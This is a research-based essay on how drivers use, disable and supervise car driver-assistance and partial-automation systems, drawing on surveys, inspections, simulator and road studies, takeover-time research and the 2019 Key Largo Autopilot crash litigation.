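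The figures still depend on wording. In the German survey, 59% of truck drivers at least sometimes do without a system, while nearly 20% frequently switch one off. None of the five surveys reports how many drivers keep a system off all the time. Which?'s 54% counts a driver who switches off lane-keeping for a mile of roadworks the same as one who switches it off at the start of every trip.

IAG also found that 57% of its drivers use the systems regularly. Since 57% and 60% add up to 117%, at least 17% of drivers must both use the systems regularly and switch at least one off. Many of them presumably dislike one system and keep the others on. Mulach's *Driver assistance tech can save lives* correctly describes the 60% as people who switch off at least one function, but AfMA, an association of fleet managers, changed this to 60% who do so "regularly". AAMI's own press release, *Car safety features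 giving Aussie drivers the ick* (2025), rounded 18% up to "one in five" and described drivers who had ever switched something off as doing so now.

The headline of Hines's article contains a larger mistake. It attributes 7,850 preventable casualties a year to drivers switching systems off, but the estimate, which IAG commissioned, assumes that every car has the systems and every driver leaves them on. Most Australian cars don't have them yet, so much of the benefit would come from fitting them.

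The surveys also disagree about which system drivers dislike most.

| System | UK drivers who turn it off at least sometimes (Which?) | German truck drivers who turn it off (ETSC) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed assistance | 46% | 16% |
| Lane-keeping | 42% | 56% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 34% | 5% |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not among the five systems | 15% |

Truck drivers may have less reason to switch ISA off because a separate limiter already caps their top speed. Among the Australians who told AAMI they had turned something off, 45% named lane systems and 17% named ACC, or about 8% and 3% of all drivers surveyed.

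Some of these answers must be wrong. In Brake's survey, 8% of drivers said they had switched off the emergency stop signal, which flashes the brake lights when the driver brakes hard, but Brake points out that drivers can't switch it off. Another 18% were unsure which safety features their cars had, so they can't reliably report what they have disabled.

### What inspectors found switched on

IIHS, the insurers' research institute, avoided this problem by checking the settings of cars that owners had brought to dealerships for servicing. The first of its two large inspections covered 983 cars from nine manufacturers (*Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, 2017), and the second covered nearly 2,400 cars around Washington, D.C. (*Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, 2024).

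| System | Switched on, around 2016 | Switched on, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lane systems | 51% | 87% |
| Front crash prevention | 93% | 96% |
| Visual speed warning | – | 71% |
| Audible speed warning | – | 14% |

IIHS attributes the rise in lane system use both to better design and to growing acceptance of safety technology. There is good evidence that design contributed. In the earlier inspection, 86% of Volvo XC90s already had their lane system on, about the average for all cars eight years later. XC90 drivers had to go through several menu steps to turn it off, while most other cars had a button. By 2024, a little over half the cars used a menu.

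Alerts had also become less irritating. In the earlier cars, drivers were more likely to leave warnings on if they vibrated the seat or steering wheel (54%) than if they beeped (46%). By 2024, four of the six manufacturers mainly used vibration or offered it as an option. Drivers left warnings on much less often in cars from the other two, which still relied on sounds and visual alerts.

The evidence that drivers increasingly accept these systems is weaker. A driver who leaves a system on because turning it off through the menu is tedious may dislike it as much as ever. Whether drivers like a system matters little for safety as long as it works without their cooperation, as automatic steering does. It matters more for a warning, which a driver can leave on and ignore.

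This may be why so many more drivers keep visual speed warnings on than audible ones. Both give the same information, but a driver who intends to speed can easily overlook a symbol on the dashboard. IIHS accepts that drivers may not notice visual warnings. We also can't conclude that 86% of drivers had turned the audible warning off, because many may never have turned it on. IIHS recommends that manufacturers deliver cars with speed warnings enabled, which suggests that some don't.

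An inspection shows only whether a system is on at that moment. In the earlier study, every lane system kept its setting from the previous trip, so inspectors could see the driver's latest choice. The same method would fail for ISA in Europe because the system turns back on whenever the car starts, so an inspector would find it on in every car, even those whose owners turn it off every morning. Inspections also miss people who don't take their cars to dealerships, and these people may have older cars or different attitudes.

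These limits help to reconcile the inspections with the surveys. Which? found that 42% of drivers with lane-keeping turned it off at least some of the time, while IIHS found it off in 13% of cars. If the 42% had it off for a third of their driving, a check at a random moment would find it off in 14% of cars. This comparison assumes that British and American drivers behave alike, which may not be true.

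### The reasons drivers give

Annoyance is the most common complaint. Of the Australians who had turned a feature off, 69% told AAMI it was annoying, distracting or too sensitive. In Brake's survey, 60% of the drivers who had switched off lane-keeping and 44% of those who had switched off ISA did so because they found it annoying. Among the German truck drivers, 53% found frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying.

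These figures don't separate false alarms from accurate ones. AAMI's answer covered both a car that keeps beeping and one that beeps when it is nowhere near hitting anything. Better sensors could fix false alarms, but they won't help a driver who dislikes accurate warnings.

Fewer people mention distrust. AAMI found that 13% of those who had turned a feature off didn't trust it. IAG's survey, which worded similar concerns differently, found that 38% of drivers considered the systems distracting and 34% thought they could get in the way of safe driving, according to *To najbardziej wkurza kierowców w nowych autach* on the Polish news site Interia. IAG respondents with high trust were also twice as likely to use the systems regularly.

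That association fits Lee and Moray's theory that people hand control to automation they trust. But daily use may also build trust, because it gives drivers more chances to learn that a system works. IAG tried to test the effect of experience by taking 50 people on a supervised drive with six systems. The number who reported no barriers to using them rose from four (8%) to nine (18%), which Hines describes as more than doubling. The second figure was measured straight after the drive, when the other 41 people still reported barriers.

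Other drivers see no need for the systems. This was the main reason drivers gave Which? for turning off speed assistance, and in AAMI's survey, 23% of those who had turned something off gave the same reason. In Brake's survey, 31% of those who had switched ISA off didn't think it would make them safer, and 28% of those who had switched off drowsiness warnings didn't know what the feature did. Training is often poor. About 32% of the German truck drivers had received no instruction on their systems, and 45% had relied on informal advice from colleagues.

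### How often ISA gets the limit wrong

Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, measured the accuracy of ISA in three cars in 2026. To gain EU approval, a system must recognise the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test route of about 250 miles, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Thatcham also scored the systems each time the limit changed.

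| Car | Correct, by distance | Correct, by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 (best of the three) | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| MG ZS (worst of the three) | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The scores can differ this much because many errors are short. Suppose a car passes ten speed limit changes in 20 miles and gets two of them wrong, each for half a mile. It is right for 95% of the distance but only 80% of the changes. Drivers probably notice the number of errors more than their length. On a commute with ten speed limit changes, the MG's driver would see two or three errors each way.

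All three cars displayed speed limits that UK roads don't have, including 100 mph. Passingham describes other cars that read unofficial 5 mph signs as 50 and a "3 t" weight limit as 30. If adaptive cruise control is set to follow the recognised limit, a misreading can make the car brake or accelerate hard.

Not every error causes a false alarm, however, because the car warns the driver only when it exceeds the limit it has recognised. One Hyundai owner told Which? that her car sometimes mistook a 30 mph zone for an 80 mph one. A driver doing 45 mph there would get no warning, although one would be justified. Thatcham's scores therefore overstate how often drivers hear false alarms, but they also reflect missed warnings, which few drivers would complain about.

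Thatcham argues that errors make drivers lose confidence in intelligent speed assist (ISA) and switch it off. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that Thatcham considers even the best of the three cars it tested too inaccurate for widespread acceptance. The argument is plausible, but Thatcham tested the cars and did not study drivers' behaviour. Comparing how often MG and BMW owners switch ISA off would help to test it. The best evidence on drivers' reasons suggests a different explanation, since most people who told Which? that they had turned off speed assistance said they didn't need it.

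### Whether the surveys could have detected impatience

None of the answers that AAMI and Brake published mentions wanting to go faster, so impatient drivers may have had to choose another answer. Two of the most common answers were that the warnings were annoying and that the driver didn't need them. Someone doing 35 mph in a 30 mph zone could truthfully say either about an accurate warning.

Lane-keeping doesn't slow drivers down, yet more drivers gave annoyance as their reason for switching it off than for switching off ISA. Impatience is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people disable safety systems in general. It could still be a main reason for disabling ISA, where drivers who say "I don't need it" may mean that they know the limit and choose to exceed it.

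Many people seem willing to admit to speeding, though they might hide impatience as a motive. Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *ISA in the USA?*, cite a survey in which about half of American drivers admitted to exceeding the limit by 15 mph or more on freeways. In their own survey, nearly half of the drivers offered a system that intervened said they would override it frequently. If drivers in Britain and Australia are equally frank, impatience is missing from the disabling surveys mainly because nobody asked about it.

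### What American drivers expect to do with ISA

Reagan and Cicchino, who work for IIHS, surveyed 1,802 American drivers in 2023. They randomly assigned each driver to read about one of three kinds of ISA: a warning, a pedal that pushes back or a speed limiter. In the descriptions, drivers could turn off any of the three for a trip and easily override the pedal and the limiter.

| Response | Warning | Pedal that pushes back | Speed limiter |
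|---|---|---|---|
| Would find it acceptable | 63.8% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| Would keep it on | 60.6% | 47.9% | 44.8% |
| Would override it frequently | Not asked | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| Acceptable if it acts at 1–2 mph over the limit | 33.2% | 30.2% | 24.8% |
| Acceptable if it acts at 5 mph over | 52.4% | 39.1% | 33.5% |
| Acceptable if it acts at 10 mph over | 79.2% | 57.7% | 54.4% |

The margin above the speed limit affected acceptance more than the type of system did. Raising it from 1–2 mph to 10 mph increased acceptance of the limiter by about 30 percentage points and of the warning by 46. New York's city fleet chose a similar margin for its limiters. California's legislature voted in 2024 to require warnings at more than 10 mph over the limit, but the governor vetoed the bill.

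The survey also provides some of the most direct evidence about impatience. Drivers rated how far they agreed that they go faster when they are in a hurry, know the road or have it to themselves. After the researchers allowed for other attitudes, each extra point on this five-point scale made drivers 32% less likely to accept a system that acted at 1–2 mph over the limit, but no less likely to accept one that acted at 10 mph over. So drivers with higher scores seem to object to strict enforcement more than to ISA itself. But the scale combines hurry with two other reasons for speeding, and it did not reliably predict whether people said they would keep ISA on.

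Frequent speeders were 21% less likely than people who rarely speed to find ISA acceptable, yet they were just as likely to say they would keep it on and 46% more likely to accept a system that acted at 1–2 mph over the limit. These results are harder to believe. The analysis controlled for how useful and effective people thought ISA was, and if speeders reject ISA largely because they think it useless, this would remove much of the difference the researchers wanted to measure.

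The warning may also have been popular partly because of how the researchers described it. They told people that it recorded no information about the driver, but gave no such assurance about the pedal or the limiter. Researchers from the Mineta Transportation Institute and San Diego State University surveyed 286 Californians, who worried about what governments and insurers might do with the data, according to Smart Cities Dive. Those drivers were also less willing to accept ISA the more control it took from them, which supports the general pattern in the larger survey.

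Reagan and Cicchino suggest that Americans may warm to ISA as it becomes common, partly because drivers would worry less about holding up traffic. Between 51% and 65% of people, depending on the system, said they would want ISA in their next car if 60% to 80% of other cars had it. However, almost the same shares found ISA acceptable in the first place. The survey had no question about whether people would want ISA if few other cars had it, so it can't show that anyone would change their mind.

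Stated intentions may also be too optimistic. About 60% of people in the survey accepted a warning, and IIHS cited as support the fact that 71% of inspected cars had visual speed warnings switched on. But the warning in the survey also made a sound or vibrated the pedal, so the 14% of cars with audible warnings on is a better comparison. Default settings may explain part of the gap, because the system in the survey came on at every start and many of the inspected ones may not have.

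### What Tesla drivers said when asked why

Open questions avoid the problem of missing answers. Nordhoff and De Winter asked their 103 Tesla users whether they disengaged Autopilot and FSD Beta, an early test version of Full Self-Driving, and why. Although the interviews were recorded on video, several people readily said that they took over when they were in a hurry. One said the car was "more careful and cautious" than the driver would be. Another didn't use the system when rushing out for a sandwich during a 15-minute break.

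Some drivers took over for fun. One would turn Autopilot off at the front of a queue at traffic lights, accelerate hard, and turn it back on at normal speed. Others preferred to drive mountain roads themselves.

Many complaints about slowness concerned junctions, where FSD Beta crept forward to check for traffic and then hesitated. Some drivers pressed the accelerator to speed it up, while others took over, often out of concern for the people behind them. One driver said they rarely intervened unless a car behind was pressuring them, and another said that most of their disengagements were out of courtesy to other drivers.

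Some interviewed drivers described a related motive, embarrassment, which doesn't appear in any of the surveys. One wanted a bumper sticker explaining that the car was a student driver. Another turned FSD Beta off when she saw a woman with a dog at a corner, because she thought the car might turn so badly that the woman would think her a terrible driver. She didn't expect it to hit them. Several interviewees said their wives refused to ride with the system on. Private drivers may therefore switch off a system that they would happily use alone on an empty road.

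Many other takeovers happened because drivers feared the system would fail. One driver waiting to turn left across traffic took over rather than find out whether the car would accelerate properly through a gap. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done. If the drivers' accounts are accurate, others were clearly necessary because the car was entering an oncoming lane or about to run a red light. One driver stopped using the system for about a month after the car braked from 80 to about 40 mph for no apparent reason.

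Two of the reasons would be easy to misinterpret in recordings. Some people switched FSD Beta off when they were tired because supervising it took more attention than they felt able to give. A researcher with only vehicle data might mistake this responsible decision for a dislike of automation. Autopilot also locked drivers out for the rest of a trip if they exceeded its maximum speed, so one driver turned it off before speeding past other cars and back on afterwards. The rule was presumably meant to discourage speeding, but it gave this driver a reason to speed without assistance.

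The interviews can't show how common any of these reasons is. Nordhoff and De Winter included reasons that came up at least five times but did not report how many people gave each one. They recruited interviewees through Tesla forums and social media; 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Some used FSD Beta mainly to test each new update. Enthusiasts like these probably tolerate more faults than most owners would, although they also encountered more faults.

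The software has changed a lot since the study appeared in 2023. Some interviewees could not go ten minutes, or even a kilometre, without intervening, and many of the errors they described should now be much rarer. But a driver who is late or enjoys a winding road has the same reason to take over as before. As the software improves, these reasons should account for a growing share of takeovers, unless drivers can also tell the car to go faster.

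## Studies of drivers supervising automation that rarely needs them

As driving software improves, drivers rarely have to take over to prevent a crash. Suppose a driver has to correct one of the car's mistakes every 1,000 miles. At 30 miles a day, that happens about every 33 days, after about 25 hours of watching the car drive correctly at 40 mph. If the mistakes come at random, one in twenty of the gaps between them will last longer than 100 days.

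Such mistakes are also hard to study because they are so rare. Fourteen people who each borrow a car for a month might together drive 12,000 miles with the automation on and encounter a dozen mistakes, too few to show how often drivers miss them. Experimenters therefore make hazards much more common than they are on the road, or stage a single one at the end of a drive. Studies of everyday driving instead record frequent behavior, such as glances at a phone, which doesn't show how many of the car's mistakes the driver would have caught.

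### Watching for hazards that the car can't detect

Eric Greenlee, a psychologist at Texas Tech University, and his colleagues have run several experiments with frequent hazards. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, so relaxation doesn't seem to explain the missed hazards.

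Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up study in which 60 licensed drivers had to distinguish vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions, intruding into the driver's lane, from vehicles that had stopped safely. The researchers told them that the car could not detect these hazards. Accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes, presumably depending on how demanding the task was. Regular breaks might prevent this decline, but accuracy was at best about 88% even in the first ten minutes, so fresh drivers would still get about one judgement in eight wrong.

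People driving by hand also become less alert, but Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, report that drivers' hazard detection declined faster with partial automation. Drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel when they detected a hazard. Over the whole 40 minutes, they did about as well with partial automation as without it.

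With automation on, Greenlee's drivers also raised more false alarms over time and got worse at telling hazardous events from harmless ones. This suggests that they were losing sensitivity, not just becoming more reluctant to respond. However, the experiment was a poor test of reluctance, because researchers need many hazards in a 40-minute drive to measure a decline, and frequent hazards give drivers no reason to grow reluctant.

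Cabrall et al. (2016) objected more broadly, having found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks that driving researchers use to study vigilance. They also found that simulator and road studies gave drivers very different instructions and conditions. But Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues saw the steeper decline on real roads too. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, they had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan while responding to a detection task. Over eight periods, drivers' performance on the task worsened more with partial automation on than with it off. They responded most slowly in the Volvo, which Biondi and colleagues attributed to the design of its displays and controls.

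Pressing a button is also easier than deciding to brake, so in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people respond with the car's real controls in the Leeds simulator. Each person drove through a town four times, by hand and with a hands-off system, both by day and after dark. Every drive included six events, such as a pedestrian who walked towards the road and either stopped near the kerb or stepped out. When driving by hand, most people reacted before the potential hazard became a real one. With automation, they more often reacted afterwards. In the event that gave them the least time, a pedestrian stepping out from the left, they then had two seconds before a collision.

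The delay may be partly due to the inconvenience of intervening. A person driving by hand can ease off the accelerator in case a pedestrian steps out, and loses almost nothing if the pedestrian stops. With the automation on, the same precaution meant cancelling the system and then switching it back on, and the researchers had asked people to keep it on as much as possible. Drivers of real cars with partial automation face a similar choice whenever braking cancels the system. If this explanation is right, wanting to leave a system on can delay a takeover even in a driver who is watching closely. Misplaced trust can't easily explain the delay in the study, because the researchers had told everyone that the system would not respond to any hazard.

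### Seeing an obstacle and waiting for the car to act

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a Volvo study of 106 employees who did not work on automation. Each sat at the wheel of a car that drove itself well around a test track for half an hour, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved to reveal the only hazard, an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. The obstacle was also briefly visible from a bend, 14 seconds before drivers reached it.

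For the first 30 drivers, the test car braked by itself. The researchers told these drivers that the car could handle the whole route but asked them to supervise it, and gave them no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. The longest look away lasted nearly 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car began to brake.

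For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake, and those who failed to act hit the obstacle. These drivers had more instruction and received reminders if they looked away.

| Preparation | Reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Half-hour lesson with videos | Eyes on the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Half-hour lesson with videos | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

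The lesson explained that the car would not detect some obstacles and that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. More than a quarter of the people who took it still crashed. The reminders increased the time drivers spent looking at the road shortly before the obstacle to about 93%, compared with 76% in the group without reminders. Of the nine people who crashed despite the reminders to hold the wheel, seven were holding it.

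Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Others said the car had seemed to be in control. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings afterwards, though, and someone who has just failed to brake may use trust to explain why.

The study is best known for finding that people crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, but looking away still seems to have mattered a great deal. The paper's percentages imply that 9 of the 60 trained drivers glanced away in the last five seconds, and that 6 of those 9 crashed, compared with 10 of the 51 who did not glance away. These numbers are small, but they suggest that keeping drivers' eyes on the road would prevent many crashes and leave a substantial number that no camera could have predicted.

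Fifteen minutes before they reached the rubbish bag, the 16 drivers with the short manual had seen the car drift into the next lane by mistake. Six of them did nothing, and after 8 to 18 seconds the car steered back by itself. This may have wrongly taught those six that the car would correct its own mistakes.

The 28% crash rate is unlikely to apply to real roads. The track had no other traffic, two staff members sat in the car, and some drivers said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. In the group with the short manual, two of the five drivers who hit the bag had decided not to intervene. Nobody drove the route by hand for comparison, so some drivers might have hit the obstacle anyway. But half an hour of good driving by the system outweighed explicit training for many people, and an owner may see months of it.

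### How attention changes over weeks

In 2012, Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on motorways, on condition that they watched the road throughout. The employees knew that cameras were recording them, but one still turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat. Because of what it saw in the trial, Google decided to build cars that need no supervision, a project that became Waymo. It did not publish figures, so the trial doesn't show how common such behaviour was.

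Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, studied inattention in ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 with ACC and Pilot Assist, which adds continuous steering. (The title uses "disengagement" to mean inattention, not switching the system off.) The joint IIHS and MIT project recorded how often the drivers took both hands off the wheel or handled a phone. Compared with manual driving, they became more likely to do these things the longer they used Pilot Assist. With ACC alone, they did them about as often as in manual driving, or less.

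Drivers' attention slipped less with ACC than with Pilot Assist, which suggests that growing comfortable in an unfamiliar car was not the only cause. Steering may keep drivers attentive, perhaps because it gives them a reason to look at the road. However, the drivers chose when to use each system, and with only ten of them, differences in roads or traffic could also explain the result.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people respond over a month to the reminders carmakers use to prevent inattention. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each borrowed a Tesla Model 3, and together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot judged drivers' attention by the force on the steering wheel, not with a camera. When a driver seemed inattentive, it first displayed a silent message, then added beeps, and finally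 slowed the car and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the silent message, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Driver had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers learned the timing of the reminders. They took their hands off the wheel more and triggered more reminders, but usually responded before the beeps began. In the seconds around the silent messages, they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving than in the first week. After a reminder ended, they took their hands off again about a second sooner.

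The silent messages became about 0.4 seconds shorter, but drivers who had their hands off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the fourth. These results only partly support Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that drivers learned to respond faster.

The drivers received a reminder every three miles on average. If the car had needed correcting once every 1,000 miles, they would have answered more than 300 reminders for each correction. They probably became good at dealing with reminders because they had so much practice. About half of the silent reminders were also mistaken, because the driver already had a hand on the wheel.

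The study can't show how attention changed over whole trips, because the researchers examined only the video around reminders. The fall in lockouts is weak evidence about drivers in general, since one person accounted for 12 of the 16 and ten others had none. The study does suggest that a few drivers will ignore every warning until the system locks them out. Such drivers are hard to detect in sample averages, but they may be the most likely to miss a real hazard.

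### Drivers who stayed attentive

Not every study finds that partial automation makes drivers less attentive. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023) tested 30 people with no experience of automation. Each drove one of five cars on two stretches of motorway, both by hand and with partial automation, then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test. Their workload in the test was higher with automation on, which the researchers take as a sign that the drivers may have been paying more attention to the road.

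The evidence for this comes from a Detection Response Task, in which the driver presses a button whenever a small light or vibration comes on. Slow or missed responses mean the driver has little attention to spare, but don't show what is using the rest. Biondi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the AAA study, also used a detection task and interpreted worsening performance as a loss of vigilance. Both interpretations could be correct. A driver who has just switched on an unfamiliar system may respond slowly at first because they are busy checking it, and half an hour later because they are losing concentration. Recordings of brain activity might have distinguished the two, but those in the AAA study did not show the same pattern as the button presses.

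*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, another study of brain responses, found nearly the opposite. Attention fell soon after automated driving began, apparently because drivers felt that little was required of them. It also fell over a long drive, whatever the level of automation. So it remains unclear whether partial automation makes people more or less attentive at first.

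Findings about what happens later are more consistent. After six to eight weeks, the AAA drivers' workload with automation had fallen on the easier stretch of motorway, and the researchers conclude that the drivers were paying less attention to driving. The cars warned them more and more often during their commutes, and the drivers said they had become more comfortable not watching the system closely. These changes seem to be due to the novelty wearing off.

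However, the AAA drivers did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks passed, and the increase was similar whether or not the automation was on, so they may simply have become used to the car. Reagan and colleagues did find a difference between automated and manual driving, but they studied a third as many drivers. The AAA drivers used automation more than 70% of the time, but less when driving was more demanding, so some of their inattention came at times when it was less likely to matter.

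The most attentive drivers in any of these studies were eight assessors from the Dutch driving test organisation, who train its examiners. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), from Eindhoven and Delft universities of technology, seated each assessor in the back of a Renault Espace behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A hidden driver at the front imitated a Level 3 system that worked in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, while the assessors described their thoughts aloud.

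Apart from a few lapses, such as a brief look at a phone, the assessors kept watching the road and checking their mirrors. One said of taking both hands and mind off driving, "for me that doesn't work". They also took control 43 times without a request. Some thought the system was too slow or left too large a gap, and stepped in to avoid holding up traffic or to get back up to the speed limit. Tesla owners gave similar reasons in interviews. It seems that even professional driving assessors will take over because the car is slow, although it permits them to do something else.

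The count of 43 doesn't show how often drivers of a real Level 3 car would do this. Experimenters controlled the requests from a keyboard, and many of the voluntary takeovers happened because two experimenters tended to let situations such as a large gap develop. The assessors also had to take over to leave the motorway, because the system did not follow the route.

Expertise probably explains part of their attentiveness. One assessor attributed it to occupational habit, and another said ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less. But the study had no comparison group of ordinary drivers, and its conditions would have kept almost anyone alert. The assessors received 88 requests to take over in under ten hours, or about one every seven minutes. They also had to describe the traffic aloud, which gave them a reason to look at it, and an experimenter in the next seat asked them where they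 were looking. The trials averaged little more than an hour, too short for the novelty to wear off.

Being watched can't be the whole explanation. Volvo's employees drove with two members of staff in the car, and without reminders some of them still looked away for long periods. Drivers in the month-long trials knew that cameras were recording them, and they became less attentive anyway. The assessors, unlike these drivers, had something to do. The experiment would be worth repeating with the same assessors, but with no commentary and only one request a month.

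### When the car hands back control

The supervision studies above mostly concern mistakes that the driver has to notice unaided. A car can also detect that it is reaching a limit and prompt the driver to take over, which should be much easier for the driver to handle. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, examined how 14 people responded when Super Cruise did this during a month of everyday driving.

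Super Cruise handed back control 265 times in 5,514 miles, or once every 21 miles. The reasons included roadworks, system failures and drivers' own actions, such as accelerating too hard. (Gershon's earlier count attributed fewer than 1% of all transfers of control to the system, whereas 265 would be about 5%, so the two counts presumably use different definitions.) In 89% of the cases the researchers analysed in detail, the car kept controlling its speed and the driver had to take over only the steering.

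When the system handed back steering, drivers responded quickly, but they looked less at the road and more at the instrument panel. The share of their glances at the road fell from 83% in the five seconds before to 68% in the five seconds after. The share at the instrument panel rose from 8% to 27%, presumably because drivers were trying to find out what had happened. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) report that glances at the road took 6.1 seconds on average to start recovering. At 70 mph, a car travels about 190 metres in that time. A spoken message, or a display that made the reason obvious at a glance, might shorten this delay.

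Drivers with at least one hand on the wheel resumed steering in 1.8 seconds, and those with no hands on it took 2.4 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. Some of the difference may be because drivers who saw roadworks ahead put a hand on the wheel, expecting to take over. But Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers reacted faster to unannounced failures in a hands-on system than in a hands-off one, so hand position probably has an effect of its own.

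Designers of Level 3 systems need to know how far in advance to ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the system reaches its limit.

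A meta-analysis found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the automation, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers take longer in heavier traffic and when they are absorbed in another task. They respond faster when the situation is urgent, but drivers with too little time tend to overreact.

Designers can't plan only for the average driver, because some drivers are much slower than the rest. Suppose that takeover times follow a typical skewed (lognormal) distribution with an average of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of half that, similar to the relative spread in some of the studies in the review. About one driver in 16 would then take more than five seconds to make a first input, and about one in 80 more than seven. In tests, researchers most often allow seven seconds between the warning and the system's limit, so the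 slowest drivers would reach the limit before touching the controls.

The studies in the review recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget suits everyone, and that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended budget averaged six seconds longer than the takeover time, so most of the budget is for what the driver does after the first input. They also warn against overly long budgets, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat an early request as a false alarm.

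One difficulty with this proposal is that takeover time depends partly on the time budget. In one experiment in the review, drivers took about 2.1 seconds on average to take over when they had three seconds and about 3.5 seconds when they had eleven. Giving a slow driver more time may therefore make the driver slower still. That is harmless if the driver uses the extra time to look around, but designers can't treat takeover time as a fixed property of the driver. The car would also need to judge the driver's state in real time, and the review describes the evidence for predicting takeover time from eye cameras and physiological sensors as still emerging.

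A driver's first input is also a poor sign that they are ready. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving. A driver who gets seven seconds' warning before the system reaches its limit may therefore be steering within three seconds, but still be working out what is around them when the car passes that limit.

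These figures apply only when the car issues a request. With partial automation, a driver may get no signal when the car fails to detect an obstacle, and can't start to respond until they notice the obstacle and realise that the car won't act. Volvo's drivers had about three seconds once the obstacle came fully into view, only slightly longer than people take on average to respond to an alarm.

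## Crash investigations and court cases

Experimenters use inflatable cars and rubbish bags as obstacles so that a driver who hits one is not hurt. After a fatal crash on a public road, investigators and lawyers may spend years working out what the driver and the car each did, sometimes to a fraction of a second. They can also compare what the driver expected of the car with what it could do.

### Key Largo, 2019

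George McGee drove about 100 miles from Boca Raton to the Florida Keys two or three times a week, and had Tesla's Autopilot on for 84% to 91% of his driving time. On 25 April 2019, he was a few miles from home, approaching a T-junction on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road. Judge Beth Bloom described what happened in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

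On this kind of road, Autopilot's adaptive cruise control capped the car's speed at 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He never pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way down, so Autopilot stayed on and kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or warn him about any of them. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, about 46 metres away at that speed, and displayed a visual alert. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously hurt.

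Driving at 62 mph instead of 45 saved McGee 22 seconds a mile. It also gave the car 90% more kinetic energy.

| Function | State while McGee pressed the accelerator |
|---|---|
| Steering | On until 1.65 seconds before impact |
| 45 mph cap | Overridden, but would resume when he released the pedal |
| Cruise control's braking | Off according to the dashboard message, though the two sides disagreed |
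| Automatic emergency braking | The two sides disagreed about whether it was on; it did not act |
| Forward collision warning | Did not sound |
| Stopping at stop signs | Beyond the car's abilities at any time |

Six years after the crash, the two sides still disagreed about which functions had been active, even though they had the car's logs to study. They had a financial interest in disagreeing, but a driver has far less information than they did. Steering is the function that a driver can most easily feel working, so someone whose car is still following the lane could easily assume that it is still detecting obstacles.

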